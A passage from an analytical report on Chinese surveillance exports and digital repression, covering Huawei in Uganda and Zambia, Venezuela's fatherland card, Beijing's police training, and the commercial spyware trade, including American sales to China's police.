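The timing also fits this explanation. The equation controls for a country's total imports, so it compares countries that bought similar amounts in different circumstances. A camera system that arrived in a quiet year should be just as useful to a dictator as one that arrived during protests. If the equipment itself made elections worse, total imports should also predict worse elections, but the published table doesn't give the estimate for total imports.

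The design also can't show whether the purchases or the decline in elections came first, because it compares only the start and end of a period of about 15 years. Elections could have deteriorated in 2010 in a country that bought its cameras in 2018. A second version of the test helps with this because it looks at the two years after purchases made during high unrest, and it also finds a decline. But the definition of high unrest is unclear. In the main text, it means years above the median, while in the note under the table it means years more than one standard deviation above the mean, which would be far fewer.

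Countries that hold no elections get the lowest possible score, so their scores can't fall. The decline must therefore come from countries that hold some kind of elections, including weak democracies. A strict dictatorship could have used Chinese cameras to become much harsher without affecting these results.

### Help from Huawei staff in Uganda and Zambia

The averages can't show how governments use the equipment for repression. The best-known account of this is *Huawei technicians helped Uganda, Zambia govt spy on political opponents*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin published in August 2019. It reported that Huawei employees had personally helped security services in Uganda and Zambia intercept messages and track people through their phones.

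Ugandan police targeted Bobi Wine, a popular musician who had become the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. According to Carter and Carter, the police installed spyware on his phone and then asked Huawei engineers, who shared their office, for help operating it. An Israeli company had made the spyware, according to The Chronicle's *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*, a summary of the Journal's report. With the engineers' help, the police got into Wine's WhatsApp group and then arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

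Huawei technicians reportedly helped Zambia's government access the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site. Police used this access to find and arrest the bloggers, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019).

Huawei and both governments denied the story. Huawei's lawyer, Steven Friedman, wrote to the Journal that the article's statements were false and that it was not a fair account of the company's legitimate business (Klein, *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*). The Journal had found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of the work or approved it (Tredger, 2019, *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa*).

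If the report is accurate, the Ugandan police already had the spyware they needed but lacked people who could use it. Huawei provided skilled labour, which would appear in a trade dataset only as part of a larger contract, if at all. The government also wanted to spy before Huawei provided its first cameras for Kampala in 2014. It had passed a law in 2010 allowing it to monitor private communications.

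### Venezuela's fatherland card

Venezuela's government gained its hold over people mainly by controlling their food, and the technology it used was simple. A Reuters investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2018) traces the country's "fatherland card" to 2008, when President Hugo Chávez sent officials to China to study identity cards, which millions of Venezuelans lacked. At ZTE's headquarters, they learned how a government could use cards and databases to track a citizen's finances, medical history and voting. "What we saw in China changed everything," said Anthony Daquin, a security adviser on the trip. Daquin later raised privacy concerns, and he says intelligence agents then beat and extorted him. He fled to the United States.

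Before buying the system from China, Venezuela signed a $172 million contract with a Cuban state company for six million cards, but the project stalled. In 2016, with hunger spreading, Nicolás Maduro's government hired Soltein, a company based in Mexico, to build a platform for tracking subsidised food parcels, which became the first database behind the card. The Chinese company ZTE supplied the card's scannable codes for less than $3 per account, and Maduro introduced the card that December.

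ZTE's role grew after opponents of Maduro hacked the database in May 2017 and deleted officials' accounts, including Maduro's own. Their leader called the hack "extremely simple". The government then hired ZTE, as part of a $70 million programme, to build a more secure database and a mobile payment system. About a dozen ZTE developers worked inside the state telecoms company. By late 2018 as many as 18 million people, more than half the population, had the card.

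The government said people needed the card for food parcels, pensions and medicine. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic, said a state doctor had refused him an insulin prescription and called him "right wing" because he had not enrolled. During the May 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up kiosks near polling stations where voters could scan their cards to register for a prize, which never came. State offices sent in lists of employees to find out who had voted.

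The database recorded whether people voted but not how, according to people who had worked on it. One organiser of food handouts said managers had told her to say otherwise, so she warned recipients, "We'll find out if you voted for or against." A government can frighten people who depend on it for food by making them believe it knows how they voted, even if it doesn't.

Su Qingfeng, the head of ZTE's Venezuelan business, said that the company had broken no laws and had no part in how the government used the data. "We don't support the government," he said. "We are just developing our market." China's clearest influence came at first, from the visit that gave Venezuelan officials the idea. ZTE later made the system larger and more secure, but the food-tracking platform had worked without ZTE's servers.

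### Tools that governments struggle to use

Many governments have bought surveillance systems that they can't use well. *The Rise of Digital Repression* (Feldstein 2021) documents several such cases, as Carter and Carter acknowledge. A command centre needs analysts who can interpret what the cameras record, officers who will act on it, and a chain of command that connects them. Feldstein expects imported tools to make repression more effective in countries with strong security services, such as Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe, and to have much less effect in weaker states.

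By May 2020 Feldstein had found advanced surveillance in 13 African countries, nine of which were introducing safe cities. He concluded that safe cities were probably not a major tool of digital repression on the continent. He called them "boutique" techniques, powerful in certain circumstances, but most governments lacked the money and skills to use them. Governments preferred blunter methods, such as cutting off the internet or arresting journalists. When they did use surveillance, it was mostly spyware aimed at particular people.

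Surveillance was also secondary in the Philippines under Duterte, although the Safe Philippines cameras attracted wide press coverage. Feldstein called surveillance "a side activity" there in a USIP interview, *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021). Duterte's main methods were spreading propaganda and harassing critics on social media, chiefly on Facebook, an American platform.

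In the same interview, Feldstein said that weak capacity limited the effect of digital repression in Uganda. The story about Bobi Wine seems to conflict with this, unless Huawei's staff did work that the police couldn't do alone. Outside engineers can help a weak state against a few prominent opponents, but watching millions of people would take far more staff than a supplier is likely to lend.

A more recent Ugandan purchase, a Russian system of digital number plates for tracking vehicles, seems to have gone worse. In October 2026 Kahinda Otafiire, a former internal affairs minister, told Parliament that the police had found it to be little more than fleet management software, inferior to Uber's. He also said he had heard that people were removing the trackers and throwing them away. He had doubted from the start that the system would work with Uganda's Chinese cameras, according to allAfrica's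 *Uganda* (2026). Otafiire had opposed the project, so he has a reason to call it a failure. Another minister, Katumba Wamala, disagreed with him about how well it works, according to The Independent Uganda's *Katumba, Otafiire disagree over functionality of ITMS tracking system* (2026).

These examples and Feldstein's fieldwork are weaker evidence than a measured effect across many countries, but they fit the statistical results. In autocracies, shutdowns had increased most ten years after a Huawei transfer, and arrests had increased least. Shutting down a network takes an order to a few operators, while arresting someone for a post requires finding the post, identifying the author and sending an officer. The largest estimated effect of Huawei's technology is therefore on a technique that has very little to do with surveillance AI, because a shutdown requires no AI and cuts the government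 off from online messages it might otherwise read.

A direct test would divide the autocracies in Carter and Carter's study by the strength of their security services. If Feldstein is right, the effects on monitoring and arrests should be concentrated in states with stronger services, and the effects on shutdowns should be more evenly spread.

### Keeping autocrats in power and creating new ones

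More digital repression doesn't necessarily mean a regime lasts longer. Carter and Carter leave open whether Huawei's technology reduces protests, coups or the chance that a regime collapses. The only direct comparison comes from Beraja and colleagues, who counted how many autocracies and weak democracies became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 countries that had imported more surveillance AI than the median during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy (about 5 per cent), compared with five of the other 23 (22 per cent).

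That difference looks large, but it involves only six countries and could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.19, well above the usual limit of 0.05. If imports made no difference, the six transitions would be scattered at random among the 44 countries. Exactly one would then fall among the 21 heavy importers 10.0 per cent of the time, and none 1.4 per cent of the time. The test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the one observed, which are five transitions among the heavy importers (6.6 per cent) and all six (0.8 per cent).

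The comparison also doesn't adjust for other factors. A country already moving towards democracy may have less reason to buy surveillance equipment when people protest, so fewer imports could be a result of democratisation rather than a cause. The figures are compatible with entrenchment but are weak evidence for it on their own. The increases in digital repression are stronger evidence, because an autocrat who can block websites and arrest critics more easily is probably harder to remove.

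There is much less evidence that imported technology turns democracies into autocracies. Beraja and colleagues found no consistent change in election quality after mature democracies bought Chinese technology during unrest. In Carter and Carter's study, the average estimated effects for democracies are mostly close to zero, apart from the uncertain increase in monitoring. However, splitting countries into democracies and autocracies is a poor way to detect democratic collapse, since a democracy that collapses may move into the autocracy sample.

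Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei's technology, shows how a strong democracy can resist misuse. President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data from across the government. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, several senior officials resigned, and Alvarado disbanded the unit. The courts and the legislature clearly influenced the outcome, but Huawei's equipment may have played no part in the affair.

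Weak democracies are at greater risk. Carter and Carter examined how the effect varied with a country's institutions and found that the rule of law, independent media and an active civil society all seemed to protect against digital repression. Where these were weak, elected governments were more likely to use Huawei's technology for shutdowns and social media monitoring than for blocking websites or making arrests. Carter and Carter call their results for democracies preliminary, partly for this reason.

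Zambia was one of these borderline countries. Carter and Carter discuss it as an elected government that misused Huawei's technology, while Feldstein classed it as competitive authoritarian, meaning it held real elections on unfair terms. Despite the spying on bloggers, President Edgar Lungu lost the 2021 election and left office. In Uganda, Museveni had ruled for decades before he bought cameras from Huawei, and he beat Bobi Wine in the 2021 election.

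## Is Beijing trying to spread its political system?

Beijing helps some authoritarian governments stay in power, but there is little evidence that it tries to turn democracies into autocracies or to make other countries copy its institutions. Chinese officials do promote their methods abroad, mainly through training courses. Most of what they do fits the single aim of protecting the Chinese Communist Party's own rule.

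Some analysts interpret this record as evidence that China is promoting its political model. Others think it wants a world in which autocracies, above all its own, are safe, and cares little whether the others resemble it. The surveillance trade may instead consist mainly of companies looking for customers. Rosemary Foot (2021), a scholar of international relations, describes much of the wider debate as a choice between defensive aims and offensive ones that would shrink the space liberal democracies need.

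### What Xi Jinping has said

On 1 December 2017 Xi told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that his party would not export China's model of development and would "not ask other countries to copy the Chinese practice", according to *China will not 'export' Chinese model* (2017), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Less than two months earlier he had told a party congress that the Chinese path "offers a new option for other countries", as quoted in RealClearInvestigations' *China and the Authoritarian International* (2017).

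In the December speech, Xi also said the party would like to bring 15,000 members of foreign parties to China for exchanges over the next five years, according to *Xi calls on world political parties to build community with shared future for mankind* on the Belt and Road Portal, a government website. The title of another article on the site reconciles the two messages, *China willing to share, but not to export Chinese model*.

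A denial like Xi's deserves little weight by itself, because a government would make it whether it had no plan to spread its system or was spreading it quietly. The denial is slightly more credible because Chinese leaders have said much the same since the late 1970s, as Weiss (2019) points out in *A World Safe for Autocracy?*. But Xi ruled out asking others to copy China, which doesn't cover persuading them or helping a dictator who has no interest in Chinese institutions.

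Xi's boasts need the same caution, since a party congress expects to hear how well the party has done. What officials tell one another about practical work is better evidence. In March 2019 China's police leaders called for "training foreign police with Chinese characteristics" to increase the influence of Chinese policing. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) also quotes Chinese writers on policing who say that work with foreign forces exports the country's "law enforcement concepts" and "value orientations". Both statements are about promoting a way of policing rather than one-party rule. Another writer, in a police university's journal, is more concerned with reputation and wants the courses to counter "false reports" about the Chinese police.

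### The case that China promotes its model

Two reports from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American foundation that supports democracy activists abroad, argue that Beijing is spreading authoritarian government. Weber (2025), in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, gives five ways in which China benefits from exporting surveillance tools:

- Chinese companies make money.
- Friendly autocrats stay in power, and they are more open than elected leaders to close security ties with Beijing.
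- Data that Chinese companies collect abroad can reach the party under the 2017 intelligence law.
- Foreign police can find Chinese dissidents more easily, and some governments, such as Thailand's, regularly hand them over.
- Chinese methods come to look normal. Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia, for example, have pursued gateways that would send all international internet traffic through a point the government controls.

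Only the last of these is about spreading a political model. Weber also infers Beijing's motives largely from its gains, but a government can benefit from a trade it did not start for that purpose.

In the China chapter of *Testing the Limits* (Sheives, Cooley and colleagues, 2026), Caroline Costello and William Nee write that Beijing now supplies "an entire operating system for authoritarian governance", including equipment, software, legal norms and trained staff. One would expect a state promoting its model to offer such a package. However, most of their examples involve different companies in different countries. Myanmar probably comes closest to having the whole package. It has censorship equipment from the Chinese firm Geedge Networks, its military regime is building a digital currency with Huawei technology, and its police have taken Chinese counterterrorism courses. But its generals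 had ruled for decades before any of this arrived.

The 2026 report also contains evidence against its own thesis. Sheives describes Chinese interference in elections as limited, because Beijing has gained leverage over political elites whoever wins. Costello and Nee expect Beijing to keep using trade and investment to gain leverage under democratic and autocratic governments alike. A state that wanted to spread autocracy would surely care more about who wins elections.

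Chinese courses for foreign civil servants are better evidence of persuasion. The Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* draws on Chinese government files about these courses and argues that in the late 2010s Beijing began to promote a model of government that puts economic development ahead of individual rights and "Western" democratic procedures. The main selling point was China's growth under party rule.

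Beckley and Brands (2022), in *China’s Threat to Global Democracy*, make the most ambitious version of the argument. They reject Weiss's view that China has no grand strategy to spread autocracy, which they quote without naming her. They argue that a government that rules without consent cannot feel secure in a world where liberal norms prevail, and that autocracies tend to fall in waves, as in Eastern Europe in 1989 and in the Arab world from late 2010. In their account, Xi knows this, and he privately told Barack Obama that China was a target of "color revolutions", popular uprisings that Beijing blames on foreign interference. He therefore sees preventing revolts abroad, and rolling back democracy there, as ways to make a revolt at home less likely. They call this "democracy prevention", a term they take from the political scientist Jason Brownlee.

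The argument is weakest where it moves from preventing revolts to rolling back democracy. An uprising in Kazakhstan might well inspire people in China, but an orderly election in Costa Rica is unlikely to. Fear of contagion is therefore a much stronger reason for Beijing to help nearby autocrats survive than to undermine distant, settled democracies. Beckley and Brands could answer that any successful democracy shows Chinese citizens an alternative. That answer is most convincing for Taiwan, whose prosperity under democracy contradicts the party's claim that Chinese culture and democracy are incompatible.

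### A world safe for the party

Weiss agrees with Beckley and Brands that the party's first concern is its own survival, but she disagrees that survival requires defeating democracy elsewhere. In her account, China has helped autocrats by protecting them at the United Nations, lending without political conditions, and showing that a country can grow rich without elections. It has also damaged free speech in democracies, especially among people of Chinese origin. But she sees these effects as results of the party's effort to secure its own position.

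Her best evidence is that Beijing has sometimes abandoned other autocrats. It voted for sanctions against Iran and North Korea. It sold weapons to Sudan's government during the mass killing in Darfur, but under pressure before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, it persuaded that government to accept peacekeepers. In 2011 it voted for sanctions against Libya and then did not block the military intervention that led to Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow, whereas a state committed to autocracy for its own sake would have tried harder to save him.

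However, much of this happened before Xi became leader in 2012, and Weiss herself notes that China learned from Libya. During Syria's civil war, Beijing vetoed resolutions that it thought threatened to remove the government by force. Weiss gave a more recent example at a seminar described in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, where she argued that Beijing has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because it fears American sanctions more than it values solidarity with another autocracy.

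Weiss also doubts that others could copy China, because its system depends on a party that reaches into every part of society. Weber replies that China's security apparatus is less unusual than people think. A decade ago, China had about one uniformed police officer for every 700 people, whereas East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166. He adds that a government can suppress protest without matching China's sophistication. This answers Weiss well on what autocrats can do with the tools, but it doesn't address what Beijing wants.

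In her 2025 testimony, Greitens reached a view similar to Weiss's, based on evidence about police and security work. Xi's idea of national security puts the party's hold on power first and treats foreign policy as a way to support it. She therefore expects Beijing to keep exporting "the tools of authoritarianism" where that makes the party safer, but thinks it is unlikely to impose a single model where that is unnecessary or counterproductive. This would also explain why strategic partnerships predict sales so well.

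Beijing sometimes says openly that it wants to keep another regime in power. When Xi visited Vietnam in December 2023, the two governments agreed to strengthen security and intelligence cooperation to protect "regime security", and specifically to prevent colour revolutions. Vietnam was already a one-party communist state, so Beijing was promising to help preserve the existing system rather than to spread its own.

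Two cases from April 2026, described by Costello and Nee, show how Beijing's efforts to protect itself can limit people's freedom to speak or meet in other countries. In Kazakhstan, a court sentenced 19 people who had protested peacefully about the disappearance of an ethnic Kazakh man in Xinjiang. The authorities had at first treated the protest as petty hooliganism but brought heavier charges days after the Chinese consulate complained. In Zambia, the government cancelled RightsCon, the world's largest annual meeting of human rights and democracy advocates, after Chinese officials objected to the Taiwanese participants.

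### Companies looking for customers

Chinese companies act much as they would if sales were their main goal. Their deals are split almost evenly between democracies and autocracies. Huawei tailors its sales material to each region's concerns, and ZTE's manager in Venezuela said the company was only developing its market. The manager's statement is as self-serving as Xi's denial, but the sales pattern supports it.

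Some of what looks like political training may also be marketing. China's Ministry of Commerce helps to organise police courses that tell visiting officers about the Communist Party's achievements and often end with a trip to see the technology that Chinese forces use. Seminars in Shenzhen in 2022 and 2023 covered safe cities and video surveillance for developing countries, and the instructors included people from ZTE.

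Sheives argues that Chinese companies often face enormous pressure to advance the party's aims, and Weber describes subsidies, free trials and state loans that help them sell in poor countries. This suggests that Beijing wants the exports, but it doesn't show why. Governments subsidise exports of many goods that have no political use, and software companies everywhere offer free trials. In the Philippines, the Chinese embassy used its influence to make sure that a Chinese company won the contract, which is also consistent with a commercial motive.

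A company may also want revenue from a contract while the state bank financing it wants influence with the buyer. Local governments and industries in China often pursue their own interests, according to Weiss, so even a clear instruction from Beijing might not explain what a Chinese company does abroad. The balance between commercial and state motives may be changing. Costello and Nee report that Chinese lenders have moved towards smaller, commercially viable projects and strategic sectors such as technology. In December 2025 Beijing's top economic agencies ordered that state capital follow national security priorities.

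### Police agreements and training

China's police work abroad is a better guide to official aims than the surveillance trade, because the state does it directly. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) identifies at least 205 agreements that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, has signed since 2006, involving at least 74 countries as well as Taiwan. The list is nearly complete for 2008 to 2018, with 122 agreements compared with 126 in the ministry's own annual figures. In 2023, Chinese sources gave a total of more than 400 agreements with 110 countries, but they seem to have counted other ministries' agreements too.

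Most of the agreements concern ordinary police matters. Of the 170 signed with a single country, 41 per cent mention transnational crime, 36 per cent drugs and 34 per cent terrorism. About 18 per cent mention protecting Chinese citizens, companies or projects abroad. Vietnam, Cambodia, Myanmar and Russia have signed the most, and the United States comes fifth. In 2006 the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, signed five memoranda with China's police minister. Britain, Spain and the Netherlands also have agreements. Signing one therefore doesn't show that a government admires the Chinese system.

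The word "terrorism" can be misleading here, though, because Chinese agreements often refer to the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism, and Beijing lets each government decide who fits the description. Zhuang and her co-authors also had the full text of only some agreements, so they classified most from titles, official summaries and news reports.

Training reaches more countries. Greitens and her colleagues documented 863 police courses or similar events for 138 countries between 2000 and 2025 and sorted them by subject. The figures below are minimums.

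| Subject | Courses | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| General police work | 246 | 103 |
| Criminal investigation, more than half of it on drugs | 172 | 77 |
| Skills, such as forensics, combat and Chinese language | 132 | 77 |
| Counterterrorism | 77 | 47 |
| Guarding events, railways and infrastructure, and using safe city systems | 65 | 32 |
| Immigration and borders | 57 | 59 |
| Public order and regime security | 53 | 32 |
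| International cooperation, including peacekeeping | 41 | 76 |

Courses on public order and regime security make up only about 6 per cent of the total, and a few of those covered disasters or epidemics. But some political training probably appears under other headings. A 2024 counterterrorism course for Pakistani police, for example, included China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness". Adding every counterterrorism course would bring the share to 15 per cent. The largest category is the vaguest. An instructor at Xinjiang Police College has also recommended keeping course content confidential because critics abroad might exploit it.

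A few of the courses served dictators directly. China's paramilitary police trained Cuba's Black Berets, a unit notorious for suppressing dissent, in riot control and sniper shooting. Chinese police also trained hundreds of members of the presidential guard in the Central African Republic.

The Solomon Islands, which has an elected government, provides better evidence than Cuba that China is promoting its own methods. In 2025 a Chinese police team spent 190 days there and visited more than 70 communities and 20 schools to promote the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era system of community policing and social control. Cuba's government already knew how to run a police state, but in the Solomon Islands Chinese officers were presenting a specifically Chinese practice to a country with no such tradition.

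Costello and Nee stress that China has trained police from 82 per cent of the world's authoritarian regimes. That is less striking given that it has trained police from 138 countries, about 70 per cent of the world's total. But these percentages understate the difference, because courses for Australia and Western Europe mostly taught Chinese to one or two officers, while other countries received more intensive security training.

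China trains a modest number of foreign police officers. In September 2024 its police minister, Wang Xiaohong, offered to train 3,000 over the following year. He claimed that China had trained 2,700 the year before, but Greitens and her colleagues could confirm only about a third of them. Over the 25 years they studied, they confirmed 12,024 trainees and estimated a total of a little over 20,000, about the number Xi promised in 2017 to train in five years. USIP's *How China Uses Police Assistance to Reshape Global Security* describes China's annual total as a fraction of what some other major powers train. Beijing either gives the programme less priority than its speeches suggest or hides much of the work.

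China has also paid for police training facilities. Researchers at the University of Texas reported in October 2026 that it had built them in at least four countries (Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan) over the previous 12 years, according to a notice published with the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025). Uzbekistan is a long-standing autocracy and Costa Rica is one of Latin America's strongest democracies, so the list shows no obvious preference for either kind of government. Greitens and her colleagues describe the effects of this training on recipient countries as "largely unknown".

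### Does this count as autocracy promotion?

China helps keep regimes in place by training the Central African presidential guard and agreeing to protect Vietnam's regime. If autocracy promotion includes helping authoritarian states stay authoritarian, China practises it. The evidence that China makes other countries authoritarian is much weaker.

Even when Beijing helps keep an authoritarian government in power, it may want a friendly government to survive and not care whether it is authoritarian. Weiss says that China has worked with incumbents of all political stripes, and finds that Chinese aid follows Beijing's political interests rather than the recipient's type of government. Research by Axel Dreher and colleagues likewise found no general preference for autocracies in Chinese development finance. This evidence suggests that Beijing often supports autocrats who are useful to it but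 rarely supports autocracy for its own sake.

Such support often fails, too. *Fears of Influence* (Kurlantzick, 2019) argues that Chinese and Russian meddling has major weaknesses, and compares two 2018 elections in countries that matter a great deal to China. Hun Sen stayed in power in Cambodia after more than three decades, while Malaysian voters removed Najib Razak, whose coalition had governed since independence. Russia has gone much further than China in defending its allies by force, yet friendly regimes have recently fallen or weakened in Syria, Venezuela, Iran and the Sahel, according to Sheives.

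How far China's political system has spread doesn't prove whether Beijing is trying to spread it. Beijing could try hard and fail, and other governments may copy China because it grew rich, without any encouragement from Beijing. In 2017 a Tanzanian deputy minister spoke admiringly of how "our Chinese friends" had blocked foreign social media and replaced it with their own, but he may have held that view without any persuasion from China.

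### Why sales figures cannot reveal intent

Chinese surveillance exports could go to the same customers whether the motive is promoting Beijing's political system, self-protection or profit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Beijing is promoting its system, and then learns that autocracies buy more than their share of Chinese cameras. Autocrats want cameras anyway, so this pattern might have an 80 per cent chance of appearing if Beijing is promoting its system and a 60 per cent chance if it is not. The person's estimate should then rise only to 31 per cent.

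Evidence that would be unlikely without a policy of promotion would count for far more, such as a leaked order for state banks to offer cheap surveillance loans only to governments that adopted Chinese-style laws. If the chance of finding such an order were 10 per cent with the policy and 0.5 per cent without it, finding one would raise the same estimate from 25 to 87 per cent.

Researchers could test Beijing's motives without leaked documents by comparing the terms of Chinese state loans for surveillance with the terms for roads or power stations in the same country. Consistently cheaper surveillance loans would suggest that Beijing wants something other than repayment, and if the discount went to weak democracies in particular, that would suggest it is trying to spread its political system. AidData's newer records, which run to 2023, cover the right period.

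Changes of government offer another test of Beijing's aims. If Beijing mainly wants friendly partners, it should court a new democratic government as readily as it courted the autocrat, but if it wants its partners to be autocracies, it should cut its support or help the old ruler's allies return. Two possible cases are Ecuador, whose government changed course in 2017 and began to investigate abuses of its Chinese-built camera system, and Zambia, whose president lost an election in 2021. Studying what Chinese banks, companies and police trainers did after twenty or thirty such changes would reveal more about those aims than counting cameras again.

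## What do surveillance exports from democracies show?

Authoritarian governments have obtained surveillance tools even when firms in democracies led the market. Such firms lead in commercial spyware, and most of the governments known to buy it are autocracies. American companies were also the largest foreign suppliers of the systems that China's police use. The record on cameras is better, since American exports of surveillance AI are not skewed toward autocracies. Sanctions and press exposure have reduced some sales, though usually years after governments began to misuse the technology.

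This evidence bears on CONTRAST, the premise that a lead by democracies would prevent the harm people expect from a Chinese lead. A fair test has to compare spyware with spyware and cameras with cameras, because a country's firms may limit their sales of one and sell the other freely.

### Who buys commercial spyware

China is not a major exporter of hacking tools. In 2016 the campaign group Privacy International listed 528 companies that sold intrusion technology. Feldstein notes that over 87 per cent were based in member states of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and 75 per cent in NATO countries. If democracies' leadership in a technology kept it away from autocrats, it should have kept these hacking tools away from them.

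Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, found that between 2011 and 2023 commercial firms sold at least 74 governments spyware or tools for copying the contents of phones that police have seized. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. V-Dem counted about 90 countries of each kind at the time, so roughly half of the world's autocracies were customers, compared with a third of its democracies.

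Firms based in or connected to Israel sold to 56 of the 74 governments. At least 26 of those 56 must have been autocracies, even if the other 18 governments all were. One supplier, Cellebrite, sold extraction tools to at least 23 governments, including those of Bahrain, China, Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. After Saudi agents killed the exiled journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Turkey, investigators found NSO's Pegasus on the phones of people close to him.

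The inventory relies on public reports, which concentrate on a few firms. NSO, Germany's FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team appear most often, partly because journalists investigated them and partly because a 2015 leak exposed Hacking Team's customers. Nobody has a good figure for the size of the market. Feldstein and Kot put global sales at over $12 billion, but the Atlantic Council could find no rigorous source for that estimate. The inventory also makes no adjustment for wealth or other trade, so it can't measure autocratic bias as the studies of surveillance AI do. But it does show that dozens of autocracies could get the tools.

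American investors have been moving into the spyware market. This counts against a defender of the racing argument who replies that Israel led the market and the United States would have behaved differently. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) maps 561 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware trade and reports that the number of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in 2024. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* gives 26 investors for Israel and 12 for Italy. These counts don't show how much money each country's investors put in.

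The American company Integrity Partners invested in early 2025 in the Israeli firm Candiru, which had been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2021. American companies need a licence to export to a firm on that list, but evidently they could still buy a stake in one. A more hopeful commentary in Lawfare argues that American ownership gives Washington more control over the industry. That could be right, but only if Washington uses that control.

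### Licences and the ways around them

Israel's government already has that kind of control. Under a 2007 law, companies need a licence from the defence ministry to sell such tools abroad. In March 2022 the ministry's export agency blocked Ukraine from buying Pegasus and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian targets, reportedly because officials feared a confrontation with Russia. An elected government thus refused the tool to a democracy under invasion, although Pegasus had already been found on the phones of Saudi critics. Israel's lead let it refuse customers, and its foreign policy influenced which ones it refused.

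European governments also license these exports. Between 2015 and 2017, EU member states approved surveillance exports at least 317 times and rejected 14 applications, an approval rate of about 96 per cent. In 2019 they granted 44 licences for listed surveillance items and denied 81, an approval rate of 35 per cent. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same products, but so large a fall suggests that licensing became stricter.

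Companies could still choose to export from the most lenient country. Bangladesh was not on Israel's list of approved buyers for sensitive technology, so the Israeli businessman Tal Dilian sold phone-interception equipment to its monitoring agency through a subsidiary in Cyprus, according to reporting that Feldstein and Kot cite. Public money from Europe, as well as from China's state banks, has supported some purchases. An EU fund for Africa enabled Niger's government to acquire phone-interception technology, and the European Commission had not carried out a risk assessment first.

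Resellers make export controls easier to avoid. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers in Mexico alone that sold Pegasus to government agencies under contracts that appeared to disguise the product and its maker. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* that Atlantic Council research found such intermediaries had enabled some sales that export controls would otherwise have stopped.

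### Infections found since 2025

Researchers keep finding these products on the devices of critics and journalists. Much of this work is by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that examines phones for traces of spyware. In January 2026 it reported that Jordan's security services had used Cellebrite's tools on the devices of civil society members (the investigation is listed in *Counterintelligence for civil society*). In October it reported that Candiru's spyware had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera through targeted ads that the victims did not have to click. Citizen Lab called this the first public confirmation of the method.

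In Serbia, where students have led a long protest movement, the digital rights group SHARE Foundation found 14 people targeted with spyware, including a member of parliament. Citizen Lab confirmed a Pegasus infection on a student activist's phone, and Amnesty International found another spyware program, NoviSpy, on two devices, according to CyberScoop. Citizen Lab also found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students.

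In these cases, operators were still using Pegasus against government critics five years after the United States blacklisted its maker. Researchers find infections only on the phones they examine, so the cases can't show whether abuse is growing.

Democracies also misuse spyware, but CONTRAST depends in part on their not misusing it. At least 14 EU member states have acquired Pegasus. In Spain, investigators found that between 2017 and 2020, Pegasus or Candiru's spyware had targeted or infected more than 65 people, most of them connected with Catalan politics and civil society. Feldstein and Kot consider the national government the likely culprit. According to The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab* page, Stelios Kouloglou was repeatedly targeted with Pegasus while he was a member of the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware.

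Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) traced the servers behind Graphite, spyware from Paragon, an Israeli firm with an American subsidiary. According to Graham and colleagues, Italy's government used Graphite on human rights defenders, although it denied spying on journalists. Paragon then ended its contract with Italy, SecurityWeek reports. A supplier that limits itself to democratic customers can still end up helping a government spy on its critics.

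### American technology in China's police systems

American companies' sales to China are the most direct test of American leadership. In the 2000s, these companies were far ahead of Chinese firms in the databases, networks and analysis software that police forces need. An Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), found that over 25 years American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to China's police, government and surveillance companies. German, Japanese and Korean firms sold to them too, but American firms were by far the biggest suppliers.

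The evidence includes tens of thousands of leaked emails, procurement records, interviews with more than 100 people, and classified blueprints that a whistleblower took out of China. The blueprints show that in 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, China's national police computer system. One Huadi blueprint contained the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule".

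IBM also licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell its i2 analysis software to Chinese police. According to AP (2025), Landasoft later copied the software and used it to build a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. The table gives some of the main findings from the two articles, with the companies' replies.

| Company | What AP reported | The company's reply or later action |
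|---|---|---|
| IBM | Worked with Huadi in 2009; its agents sold i2 to Chinese police through the 2010s | Calls any such dealings "old, stale interactions"; says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police |
| Cisco | A 2008 presentation said its products could identify over 90 per cent of online material from Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement | Disputes involvement in abuses and describes such sales as legal exports of off-the-shelf goods |
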